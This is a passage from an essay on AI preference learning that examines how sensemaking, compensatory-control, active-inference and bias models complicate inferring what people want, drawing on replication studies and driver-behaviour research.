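Johnson and colleagues give the example of a widow who wakes to a strange noise. She considers whether a burglar or a cat explains it better, and settles on the story that feels right. She uses that story to imagine what would happen if she investigated, stayed in bed, or took a baseball bat downstairs. She imagines one future for each action instead of averaging over several, and takes the action whose future feels best. Her conviction keeps her going when she has doubts on the stairs. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The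 role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, had earlier proposed that such stories let people act when the usual assumptions of decision models fail. Johnson and colleagues add that people pass parts of their stories on, so the widow may have heard hers from a neighbour.

Assigning the widow numbers, which the theory says she lacks, shows how this could mislead a learner. Suppose a burglary would do her 20 units of harm, and calling the police would prevent that harm but cause her 4 units of trouble and embarrassment. If she weighed both possibilities, she would call whenever the chance of a burglar was above 20%. If she acts on whichever story is more likely, she calls only when that chance is above 50%. A learner that assumes she weighs the chances will infer from her switch at 50% that a burglary would do her only 8 units of harm. The learner made the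 opposite mistake with the man at his door, greatly overestimating his fear of burglary.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that people always have settled values for a machine to learn. For example, a woman might be choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, neither of which seems better to her. If the clarinet job paid 1% more, it would be a better job, but still not clearly better than the law. No reward function can represent this, because if the two careers had equal values, any improvement would put the clarinet ahead. The Boltzmann model can reproduce her behaviour if the careers have almost equal values, so that she picks each about half the time. But the same model would describe someone choosing between two brands of salt, whereas her choice matters enormously to her and she can't resolve it.

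Values can also change in ways people don't foresee. Johnson and colleagues mention the decision to have a first child, which people make before parenthood has changed their priorities.

### Which assumptions the theories reject

The theories disagree with preference learning in different places:

| Theory | Does the wish exist before the act? | Does it stay fixed? | Does it concern outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
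| Weick's enactment | Often not, because people find reasons afterwards | No, because acts shape later reasons | It can |
| Drive for sense-making | Yes | It can | Not only, because people also want things to make sense |
| Conviction narrative theory | Goals do, but people rank the options with the help of a story | No | Yes, but people judge one imagined outcome per option |

If people have a drive for sense-making, the inference method needs the least change, because a designer can add a term for that drive and keep the rest. If enactment is common, the learner also needs a model of how each choice alters the next. If people choose by stories, the learner has to identify which story a person has adopted, and asking her could often be easier than watching her.

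### Do the theories predict anything?

All three theories are stated mostly in words, and they can explain opposite outcomes after the event. Weick can attribute the woman's sticking to her new routine to commitment, and her dropping it to the weak preconceptions and flawed memories that he says are usual and explain why people seldom get trapped in their interpretations. A drive for sense-making could lead people to seek information or to resist it, and a conviction narrative can stay firm or absorb new evidence.

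Weick changed his reading of the Bhopal disaster. In 1988 he used it to show how action and understanding shape each other. In 2010 he argued that this link had broken down at Bhopal because people doubted too little, seldom revised their ideas and acted mindlessly. Both readings are reasonable, but nobody could have used the theory to predict which one would apply.

Another objection is that the older theories may be able to accommodate the new ones. *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023) argues that classical decision theory assumes so little about psychology that it need not conflict with conviction narrative theory. A person might choose by stories and still behave as though she had a reward function. Johnson, in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, answers 13 objections and maintains that narratives serve the function of probabilities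 under radical uncertainty. He notes that most critics accepted that narratives are important but disagreed about what radical uncertainty is.

The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that the theories make comparative predictions. Johnson and colleagues cite experiments in which Pennington and Hastie gave people realistic trial evidence. Scrambling the order of the evidence made it harder to build a coherent story, and the verdicts shifted dramatically. People who just added up the evidence should have reached much the same verdicts either way. Weick's theory also implies a testable prediction, that people will produce stronger justifications for a public, irreversible choice than for a private one that is easy to undo. The standard approach is flexible too, since any behaviour fits any reward function until someone makes assumptions about the planner.

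This reply answers only part of the objection. The theories predict the direction in which a story or a public commitment will change a person's choices, but not the size of the change, which a learner also needs to know. For now, the theories are more useful for finding explanations that a learner should consider than for estimating how probable those explanations are.

### Does losing control make people seek order?

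Psychologists have repeatedly tested the compensatory control hypothesis, which holds that people who lose personal control seek order or powerful outside agents to make up for it. If it were right, a learner could expect the woman to cling to routine after two weeks of builders, and could give less weight to what she seemed to want during that time.

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, reported six experiments that supported it. In one, people tried to identify a concept while receiving random feedback, which their answers could not affect. They then looked at 12 grainy pictures from which the researchers had removed the hidden image. On average they saw something in 5.2 of the pictures, compared with 3.5 for people who had received no feedback. In another experiment, everyone recalled a threatening event, but only some recalled one they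 could not control. Those people saw more images in random dots and were more likely to suspect a conspiracy.

The experiments had only about 25 to 50 participants each. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledge this but argue that the consistent results make up for it. The p-values make that consistency less reassuring. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Nine of the ten main comparisons had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and the tenth was 0.09. An effect strong enough to show up so regularly should have produced some much smaller p-values.

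Kay and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to religion. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) describes their experiment. Participants recalled a pleasant event over which they had either total control or none, then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls what happens in the world. Those who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed more strongly in a controlling God. The effect disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller. But each group had only nine people, and Hoogeveen and colleagues calculate that an experiment of that size had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect as large as later research suggested.

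Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015) pooled 55 studies from this later research and found a moderate average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. Van Elk and Lodder repeated the analysis in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) and found strong evidence that unsuccessful studies were missing from the published record. Hoogeveen and colleagues report that correcting for this lowered the correlation to about 0.19. Van Elk and Lodder also ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect agents. They found no evidence that threatening people's sense of control increased any of these, and some evidence that it did not.

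Kay himself joined Hoogeveen and colleagues to repeat the experiment on God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They set the analysis plan before collecting data. Belief among the Dutch averaged 2.55 on a seven-point scale after recalling a lack of control and 2.76 after recalling control. Among the Americans, the averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch results were about 5 times as likely if the recall task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the American results were about 11 times as likely.

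### What the memory tasks change

Hoogeveen and colleagues also found in their replication that the task did not work as intended. People remembered having little control over the event, but they felt no less in control of their lives. This is hardly surprising when the event was pleasant, as it was for one participant whose neighbour quietly paid for dinner. The replication therefore did not test what happens when people lose their sense of control. But Kay and colleagues had used the same task, so their result is now weak support for the hypothesis. The task had lowered felt control in their separate pilot study, and perhaps it did for their participants.

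*What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of the memory task with 506 people and found that none changed felt control alone. When participants could recall any event, those who described a lack of control felt less in control of their lives, but they were also in a worse mood and found the task more tiring. Asking only for pleasant events removed the differences in both emotions and felt control. Asking only for unpleasant events lowered felt control, but the people who had to recall an unpleasant event they *had* controlled found this exhausting, and many may have dropped out for that reason.

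Mood could therefore explain some of the early successes. *Lacking Control* (2011) found that people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more patterns that were not there, while those who lacked it in good circumstances saw fewer than people with full control. The memories are also very mixed. When Bukowski and colleagues examined 627 descriptions from earlier studies, 34% of those meant to be about a lack of control described someone trying to influence events, and 21% had a happy ending.

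Experiments in which felt control did fall are more informative. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) compared the free-choice version of the task with describing last night's dinner. In their first study, which analysed 272 people, felt control was 2.64 on a four-point scale after recalling a lack of control and 2.96 after recalling dinner. Yet belief in conspiracies was slightly lower in the group that felt less control (3.66 compared with 3.99 on a seven-point scale), though this difference could be due to chance. Because answering questions about control might have restored it, the researchers left those questions out of another study, but this made no difference. In six studies, they found no effect of the control tasks on conspiracy beliefs.

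A defender of compensatory control could reply, as Stojanov and colleagues do, that conspiracy theories are a poor source of comfort because the conspirators mean harm. Perhaps people who lose control find order somewhere more pleasant, such as a tidy kitchen. This is possible, but the hypothesis becomes very hard to test if every failed prediction can be explained by saying that people found order somewhere the researchers didn't look.

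Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026), in *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, expected people whose control was threatened to pay closer attention to their own group's norms, but they found no convincing evidence of this in five studies. Their results provide little evidence about order-seeking in general. In the first study, most participants remembered nearly all the norms anyway, which left almost no room for improvement.

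### Feeling less in control and wanting more order

The finding that people who feel less in control of their lives tend to believe more in conspiracies has held up better. In the first two studies by Stojanov and colleagues, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.22. Hoogeveen and colleagues found a weak relationship in the same direction between felt control and belief in a controlling God among Americans, but none among the Dutch. These relationships are too weak to help a learner much, since at a correlation of −0.24, differences in felt control account for less than 6% of the differences in belief. Belief may also reduce felt control, because someone who thinks that God or a secret group runs the world has a reason to feel less in control of her own life.

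A serious loss of control may still make people seek order. A memory task that takes a few minutes is a poor substitute for illness, unemployment or even two weeks without a kitchen. Whitson and Galinsky point out that Trobriand Islanders have far more rituals for fishing in the deep sea, where storms come suddenly, than for fishing in shallow water. But the deep sea is also more dangerous, so the fishermen may be responding to danger rather than to a lack of control.

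None of this is much evidence against Weick's theory, which is about unclear situations rather than lost control, or against the idea that people like order for its own sake. But it does mean a learner has little reason to treat the woman's return to breakfast at seven as a short-lived reaction to the builders. She may just like having breakfast at seven. An assistant that discounted her routine would be overriding what she seems to want because of a hypothesis that has failed most of its larger tests.

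## Models in which people act to make their predictions come true

Active inference is a broader theory than the compensatory control hypothesis, which is about people who have lost control. It holds that people always act to make the world match what they expect, as the woman does when she puts her kettle back to the left of the stove. Researchers have written the theory as equations and fitted them to behaviour, so a learner can use them to calculate how probable each action is, which it cannot do with the theories of sensemaking. But the equations represent what a person wants in the same form as what she expects, which makes it harder to tell which of the two explains an action.

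### Predicting a cup of tea

The theory grew out of an account of perception called predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly guesses which signals will arrive next from the eyes and ears. Scientists used to think that the brain mostly builds up a picture of the world from these signals as they arrive. On the newer account, the brain mainly passes inward the difference between the guess and the signal, known as the prediction error, and revising the guess reduces this error.

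In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit explains how active inference extends this to action. Suppose a man predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. His hand is empty, so there is a prediction error, which he could remove by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. According to the theory, the same machinery in the brain does both. It infers where his muscles are most likely to be, given that he will be holding the cup, and the muscles move until they match.

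A person who could revise every prediction would have little reason to act, and could just sit somewhere dull where nothing surprised him. The theory therefore needs some expectations that do not change, called fixed priors. A man who gets cold still expects a normal body temperature, so the error remains until he warms up. He also learns from experience that he usually wears a sweater when it is ten degrees outside, and this expectation works like a goal because it leads him to pick up a sweater on his way out.

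Kulveit thinks that neuroscientists now largely accept predictive processing but still disagree about active inference, and that nobody has finished the mathematics.

### Expected free energy

A person can't know her prediction errors before she acts. The theory instead gives each action a score called expected free energy, G, and people favour actions with low scores:

G(a) = Σ Q(o | a) × ln(Q(o | a) / P*(o)) + Σ Q(s | a) × H(s)

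The left sum is over everything she might observe, and the right sum is over every possible state of the world.

- a is the action, o is an observation, and s is the state of the world that produces the observation.
- Q(o | a) and Q(s | a) are the probabilities she gives to each observation and each state if she takes the action.
- P*(o) is the preferred distribution, which gives a high probability to the observations she wants.
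- H(s) is the entropy of her observations in state s, a measure of how unpredictable they would be even if she knew the state.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left-hand sum is the gap between what she predicts and what she prefers. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The right-hand sum is the expected ambiguity. Trying a loose door handle in the dark is ambiguous, because a locked door may rattle on one try and hold firm on the next. Switching on the light and looking at the bolt is less ambiguous, so it has a lower score. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) use a version with two more terms, which favour actions that help the agent learn how its world works (*Prior preferences in active inference agents*). People in these models therefore look for information without first working out how much it would help them make a decision.

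Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) turn scores into choices in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(−G). This is the Boltzmann formula with −G as the value and β set to 1. So active inference keeps the standard model's account of noise but replaces its account of what people are trying to achieve.

### When the goal is an expectation

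Ordinary preference learning represents beliefs as probabilities and rewards as numbers on another scale, but these models represent both beliefs and preferences as probabilities of the same observations. Torresan and colleagues describe the preferred distribution as showing which states or observations "are more likely for the agent". If an agent badly wants to reach one corner of a maze, its preferred distribution puts nearly all the probability on being in that corner, as its beliefs would if it were almost certain of getting there.

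This can go wrong if an expectation that guides a person's actions comes from bad experiences. Suppose a woman has had so many rejections that she expects a job interview to succeed with probability 0.2, and that this expectation has become her preferred distribution. If she prepares, she will succeed 90% of the time. If she turns up unprepared, she will succeed 20% of the time. The result will be clear either way, so the ambiguity is zero. The gap for preparing is

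0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.15

The gap for turning up unprepared is 0, because she then fails exactly as often as she expects. She is more likely to choose the option with the lower score, and the formula for choices predicts she will go unprepared 76% of the time.

A learner might treat the logarithm of each expectation as a reward. Success then gets ln 0.2, or −1.61, and failure gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, so the learner infers that she prefers failure by 1.39 points. An assistant that trusted this inference would help her fail, for example by withholding the interviewer's address, even though she may be miserable every time she fails.

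The table adds the option of skipping the interview, which guarantees failure, and shows how the scores change if her preferred distribution gives success a probability of 0.99.

| Action | Chance of success | Gap if P*(success) is 0.2 | Gap if P*(success) is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 90% | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| Turn up unprepared | 20% | 0 | 3.19 |
| Skip the interview | 0% | 0.22 | 4.61 |

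Skipping would be the best choice for someone who simply valued failure. For the woman in the example, it is slightly worse than turning up unprepared, because she expects to succeed now and then. A learner could in principle use this to tell the two motives apart, but the difference in behaviour is small. When those are her only two options, she skips 44% of the time if she is matching her expectations and 57% if failure is her reward. A learner would typically need to see about a hundred such choices before the odds favoured one explanation by 20 to 1.

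### Kulveit's argument about goals and beliefs

Kulveit argues in a 2018 essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, that if motives affect behaviour only through a complicated world model full of beliefs, it is hardly possible to separate the motives from the beliefs. Someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that a learner cannot separate a person's goals from her biases by observing her behaviour alone. Kulveit's worry goes further, since even a learner that could look inside her head might not find a separate list of goals there.

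A second problem in the essay is that if people's values depend on their models of the world, it may be unclear what they value in situations those models don't cover. The job applicant has expectations about interviews but perhaps none about a world in which nobody needs a job. A learner that extends her values to that world may attribute values to her that she doesn't have.

Kulveit also doubts that one reward function can describe a whole person. One part of a mind may track hunger and another social status, and the person's actions depend on how these parts compete or bargain. When the parts reach a stalemate, she may do nothing, and a learner could mistake her conflict for indifference, as in the choice between the clarinet and the law. But a commenter on the essay thinks it would be good news if minds were collections of agents with clear goals, because an AI could look for a fair compromise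 between them.

If wants and expectations share machinery, wants should also influence expectations. In the podcast, Kulveit suggests that someone who hopes to meet a friend will more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's, and that such wishful thinking could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. But wishful thinking is already familiar and has other possible explanations, so it is only weak evidence for the theory.

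Kulveit presented the 2018 model as a best guess, and put the probability that active inference is a basic design principle of the mind at 60%. Its boldest prediction was that people will tend to act in ways that prove their models right, even when this does them real harm. The commenter replied that social animals benefit from being seen to be right, which could produce the same habit. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could give a solitary animal false feedback, so that it thought it was further from its goal than it was, and then correct the feedback. An animal that dislikes prediction errors might go back to where it had thought it was before carrying on. But it might also go back because it knew the way from there, so the result would be hard to interpret.

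### Could prediction error be the basis of human values?

The same premise can support a much more hopeful conclusion. If wanting something is just a prediction error that a person acts to remove, and feeling good is the error shrinking, then her values are the expectations she works to maintain. Scientists might one day measure these expectations in the brain. The learner would then have a more direct record of her wishes and would not have to infer how she turns them into actions. The premise would also explain why the familiar things in the woman's kitchen feel good to her, since they are easy to predict, and why she feels a loss when they change.

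However, people often like surprises. The commenter on Kulveit's essay compares two artificial agents from a paper by Ring and Orseau. The first, built to predict accurately, learns for a while and then tries to remove everything new from its surroundings, while the second, built to gain knowledge, never stops trying new things. The commenter finds the second much more human. Engineers commonly reward learning machines for exploring, because curiosity helps the machines learn, and evolution might have done the same for people.

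A defender of the theory could answer that people expect a certain amount of surprise and feel uneasy without it. This is possible, but then the theory, like the theories of sensemaking, can explain a taste for routine or novelty only after it has been observed.

It is also easy to overestimate how much people care about predictability. Anyone who has learned what she likes will do it often, so she will seem to seek the familiar even if she doesn't like routine.

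Finally, people treat wanting and predicting differently. A man who is sure that it will stay dry leaves his umbrella at home, while one who merely wants it to stay dry takes it with him. If wishes and predictions are fundamentally the same, the theory still has to explain why people usually distinguish them so well.

### Does active inference create a new problem?

One objection to Kulveit's argument is that these models can represent a person who pursues her goals. As the table shows, someone whose preferred distribution gives success a probability of 0.99 prepares for her interview. Torresan and colleagues showed something similar with simulated agents that had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. When they gave ten agents a definite preferred square for every step, all ten reached the far corner in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final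 goal were less reliable, but after an early learning period and a temporary collapse in performance, at least 60% of them reached the corner in most attempts.

The formula also represents pessimism separately from preferences. Suppose the woman's preferred distribution gives success 0.99, but she wrongly believes that she will succeed only 20% of the time whether or not she prepares. Preparing and not preparing then both have a gap of 3.19, so she has no reason to prepare and gives up, even though she is not aiming for failure. An assistant could help her by showing her that preparation works. This would not help in the original example, where she avoided preparing because she already knew it worked.

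So the expected-failure example assumes that the expectations in P* drift towards whatever a person has experienced, which the equations do not require. Some expectations seem to drift this way, as in the sweater example, but others, such as those about body temperature, seem not to. Kulveit agrees that the basic theory leaves the origin of goals open, and gives only a 10% probability that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the theory's main architect, has explained it completely. Experiments would have to test whether years of rejection can turn into a preference for rejection. Unless someone shows that this happens, a learner should consider an ordinary false belief a likelier explanation of why the person in the example didn't prepare.

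Another objection is that beliefs and values are already entangled in ordinary decision theory. The commenter points to a result about the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which rests on foundations by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank pieces of news by how good things would be, on average, if the news were true. The result is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same ranking.

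Suppose Ann and Beth are each planning a picnic:

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ann's value | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Beth's probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Beth's value | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

Beth is more hopeful about the weather, but she minds rain more. These differences cancel out, so the two women rank every possible forecast in the same order. For example, each would be equally pleased to hear "it will be cloudy" or "it won't be cloudy". A learner that knew only which news each woman preferred could not tell which of them was more hopeful.

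The learner could find out by offering them gambles whose odds it controls. Given a choice between certain cloud and a fair coin toss between sun and rain, Ann would be indifferent, whereas Beth would take the cloud. Kulveit replies that the Jeffrey-Bolker result describes a different and more limited problem, because it allows only certain exchanges between belief and value and leaves the person's decisions unchanged. That seems right, but the result still shows that a learner can face this difficulty without any theory of prediction errors.

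One can rewrite almost any values as predictions, and this is the most damaging objection to the hope of basing values on prediction error. Given any reward function, one can set P* proportional to exp(reward). The logarithm of P* is then the reward plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. For example, a person who values success two points more than failure is redescribed as expecting success with probability 0.88. The claim that people act to fulfil their predictions therefore rules out hardly any values until someone specifies the predictions, which is as hard as specifying the rewards.

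The two versions differ slightly because the gap also penalises actions that succeed more often than she expects. If she expects to succeed with probability 0.88, the gap is 0 for an action that succeeds 88% of the time and 0.13 for one that always succeeds, so she prefers the action that sometimes fails. Most people would surely choose the certain success. A modeller can make this effect negligible by setting the expectation close to 1, as in the last column of the interview table, but then the model behaves much like one with a strong ordinary reward.

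### Learning what experts expect to see

If preferences are expectations, a learner could try to estimate them directly from what people experience. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, tested this with expert demonstrations of simulated control tasks. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations to predict what an expert would see next, and used its prediction as the preferred distribution. An agent then earned a reward for seeing what the expert would probably have seen, plus a bonus for gathering information.

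One of the tasks was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The car has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed, so an agent that always prefers to be near the goal gets stuck. The learned preferences avoided this problem because they depended on where the car was. Shin and colleagues report better results than an older form of inverse reinforcement learning on this task and on a pole-balancing task. Directly copying the expert's actions worked about as well for the car and better for the pole. The information bonus made little difference.

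The method works because the demonstrators are experts, so what usually happens to them is mostly what they want. That assumption fits ordinary life poorly. When a commuter sits in the same traffic jam every morning, each minute in the jam is usually followed by another, so a learner using this method would give traffic jams a high preferred probability. It would make the same mistake with the job applicant, whose record contains mostly rejections.

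### Estimating what drivers want and what they believe

Wei and colleagues fitted an active inference model to real drivers. They selected 1,254 cases of one car following another, lasting 14 seconds on average, from drone recordings of a 175-metre stretch of Chinese highway. They used the drivers' accelerations to estimate what the drivers preferred, how they thought the traffic would develop, how they interpreted what they saw, and how far ahead they planned.

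They found that the accelerations could not determine all of these parameters, which they describe as "fundamentally unidentifiable". Suppose a driver stays close to the car in front. She may like a small gap, or she may expect the car in front to pull away and leave the larger gap she prefers. Both explanations predict the same acceleration. A self-driving car that wrongly assumed she likes small gaps would follow other cars more closely than she wants.

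To choose between such explanations, Wei and colleagues added a prior that gave more weight to candidates whose model of traffic better predicted what the drivers went on to see. The resulting preferences look sensible. The model driver most prefers to be 18 metres behind the car in front and moving at the same speed. But the prior assumes that drivers predict traffic well. If a driver stays close because she wrongly expects the other car to speed up, the method will tend to explain her behaviour as a preference for small gaps. The assumption is reasonable for an average over many experienced drivers, who have had plenty of practice at predicting traffic, but riskier for any one of them.

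On new recordings from the same lanes, the active inference model predicted accelerations better than a standard rule-based model and two neural networks. In the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and lighter, it did as well as the neural networks and again better than the rule-based model. Wei and colleagues also let each model drive a simulated car behind a recorded one. One of the neural networks stayed closest to the real drivers' positions, and the active inference model came next. But the active inference model sometimes ran into the car in front in dense traffic, which the rule-based model never did. How often it crashed depended heavily on the random starting point of its training.

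Wei and colleagues traced one of these crashes to the model's beliefs. The recordings contained no crashes, so the model had not learned to recognise when one was about to happen. They replaced its beliefs about traffic with simple physics and kept the preferences it had learned. The new version avoided every crash in the same tests, although it strayed far from the human drivers' positions more often. Preferences learned together with one set of beliefs still produced sensible driving with another. This is the best practical evidence that separating preferences from beliefs is worthwhile, even if the separation rests on an assumption.

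### Explaining why drivers crash

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) models what drivers do in an emergency. The simulated driver estimates another car's movement from the car's apparent size and how fast that size grows. It generates many possible paths for the other car and gives more weight to those that follow traffic rules. It keeps to its current plan until the accumulated evidence that the plan will end badly passes a threshold. It then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy.

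The researchers chose the driver's preferences themselves, which are to keep its speed, stay in its lane, brake and steer gently, avoid collisions and leave a safety margin. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to match how humans behave when a car in front brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car swerves into their lane. Then they tested the model, with the same settings, on a situation where a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection without giving way.

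In the swerving situation, most people in a driving simulator escaped when the oncoming car cut across steeply or came only partly into their lane, but most crashed when it came straight at them at an intermediate angle. The simulated driver showed the same pattern, crashing in 82.3% of its runs at the intermediate angle. The researchers also compared it with people in two versions of the intersection situation, with 26 people in each. Like them, it usually avoided a car that pulled out from a standstill and often hit one that came through without stopping. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs, though the people's reaction times varied more. That is an impressive result for a situation that played no part in setting up the model.

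Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. When the simulated driver made a single definite prediction about the other car, it avoided every crash in the swerving and intersection situations. When it stopped expecting the other car to follow the rules, it avoided nearly every crash at the intersection. Comparing ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate at the intermediate angle from 82.3% to 51.6%.

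None of these changes affected how much the driver disliked crashing. A learner that watched the original driver and assumed it had accurate beliefs and unlimited time to plan would have to attribute its crashes to a weak dislike of collisions. That conclusion would be obviously absurd for human drivers, but a learner could easily make the same mistake about a less obvious preference, such as how much a person cares about being on time.

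Removing the drive to gather information changed almost nothing apart from reaction times to the braking car. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it their model is conceptually similar to an established method from control engineering. They find that the drive matters more when something blocks the driver's view. But in these emergencies, the model's success is better evidence for its account of perception, expectations about other drivers and limited planning than for the theory that people act to fulfil their predictions. The researchers also set the preferences by hand, so a good match shows that those preferences are compatible with human behaviour, but a different set might fit just as well.

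The collision model assumes that the other car does not react to the driver. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues) extends an earlier driver model to two road users who respond to each other. This makes preferences even harder for a learner to infer, because someone who slows down to let another car through may be polite, or may doubt that the other car will stop.

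The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) helped develop the collision model and uses it as a benchmark for how well its own cars avoid crashes. For this purpose, the model only has to brake and steer as a careful, competent person would. An assistant that drives for someone, however, has to infer why she drives as she does, because it should copy her preference for staying close to the car in front but not her mistaken belief that the car is about to speed up.

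## Modelling systematic biases instead of random error

A learner needs a model of a driver's mistakes to infer what she wants without copying those mistakes. The Boltzmann model treats them all as random. A systematic-bias model attributes them to a pattern, such as impatience or a false belief, which the learner estimates along with her preferences. This can work very well if the designer knows which bias to expect. A wish for control is harder to handle because the designer can model it as a bias or as part of the reward, using the same number, and both versions predict the same trips.

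### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers the preferences of people who give in to temptation. It uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away counts for 1 / (1 + k × t) of its full value, and k sets how impatient the person is. A person with k = 0.2 values $110 tomorrow at about $92, so she takes $100 today instead. But she values $100 in 30 days at $14.29 and $110 in 31 days at $15.28, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

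In the researchers' simulated town, people walk to lunch past a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice prefers the café and takes the shortest route there, which leads past a doughnut shop. She doesn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts will be up close, and she eats there instead. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

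The learner considers a grid of possible people who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how impatient and how erratic they are, and whether they foresee their own impatience. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed walk, then applies Bayes' rule. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very erratic or prone to temptations she doesn't foresee. If she is prone to temptation, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

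The learner infers Beth's beliefs in the same calculation. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. The learner assigns a probability to this explanation and to the one about temptation.

Modelling a systematic bias can reverse what a simple count of choices suggests. Evans and colleagues showed a learner that accounted for impatience three lunches by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The learner gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't account for impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

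The researchers compared these inferences with people's. A group of 120 people who had already seen someone go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best for a walk like Beth's. People who knew nothing about the walker mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the learner also ranked those explanations higher. Asked about the three lunches, 54% of 50 people thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The comparison is better evidence that the learner's explanations match the ones people consider than that its conclusions are correct.

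Human judgment is also a doubtful standard for deciding whether a wish for control is a preference or a bias. If most people would call a driver stubborn for ignoring a faster route, a learner tuned to agree with them would treat her wish for control as a bias. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

### Impulses and deliberate goals

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) explains temptation differently, by dividing the person into two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and proposes an action. System 2 deliberates and can override the proposal, but doing so takes self-control. Self-control carries a penalty equal to the amount system 1 gives up, multiplied by a number ψ.

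Suppose a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. The doughnut needs no self-control, so its total is −1. The smoothie's total is 1 − ψ, so she drinks it if ψ is at most 2. When she orders for tomorrow, both systems discount the snacks' values. If system 2 discounts them to 90% and system 1 to 50%, she orders the smoothie as long as ψ is at most 3.6. If ψ is 3, she eats a doughnut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

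Peysakhovich shows that a learner can misjudge such a person, and recommend changes that make her worse off, if it assumes she has a single consistent set of goals. He adapts an inverse reinforcement learning method to infer both systems' goals. The model also gives a clear test of whether a change has helped her, if system 2's goals are the ones she really has.

The inference about the invented driver depends on that proviso. Her own route is worth 9, the navigation app's route is worth 10, and turning down the app's suggestion adds 1.5. Suppose the designer assigns the 1.5 to system 1, as an impulse to overrule the app, and sets ψ at 1. Accepting the app's route then requires self-control, which lowers its total by 1.5 to 8.5. Her own route is half a point ahead, so with β at 2 she takes it 73% of the time, as she did when the 1.5 was a control value. But the learner now infers that she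 really wants the app's route, and that an assistant would help her by driving it without asking. If the designer assigns the 1.5 to system 2 instead, the learner infers from the same trips that she wants to choose.

Dual-system models also explain why people pay to remove options, for example by hiring a trainer to get them out of bed for a workout. A learner could easily mistake this for a negative control value when the person only wants protection from temptation. But temptation does not explain well why some people in Freundt and colleagues' study paid to let a stranger choose between two lotteries, because they liked both lotteries equally.

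### When a known bias helps the learner

Chan and colleagues found that biased people are often easier to learn from than people who plan perfectly, if the learner knows the bias. They modelled each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For example, a short-sighted person ignores rewards more than a few steps away, and an optimist inflates the probability of good results. The researchers simulated people with each bias in small random worlds and measured how much probability a fully informed learner gave to the true reward. Every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting where the learner gave the true reward more probability than it did with perfect planning.

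Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A driver who always takes the better of two roads reveals which one is better but not by how much. If she sometimes errs and we know how her error rate depends on the difference between the roads, we can infer that difference from how often she errs. With β = 1, she takes the worse road 27% of the time if it is one point worse and 5% of the time if it is three points worse.

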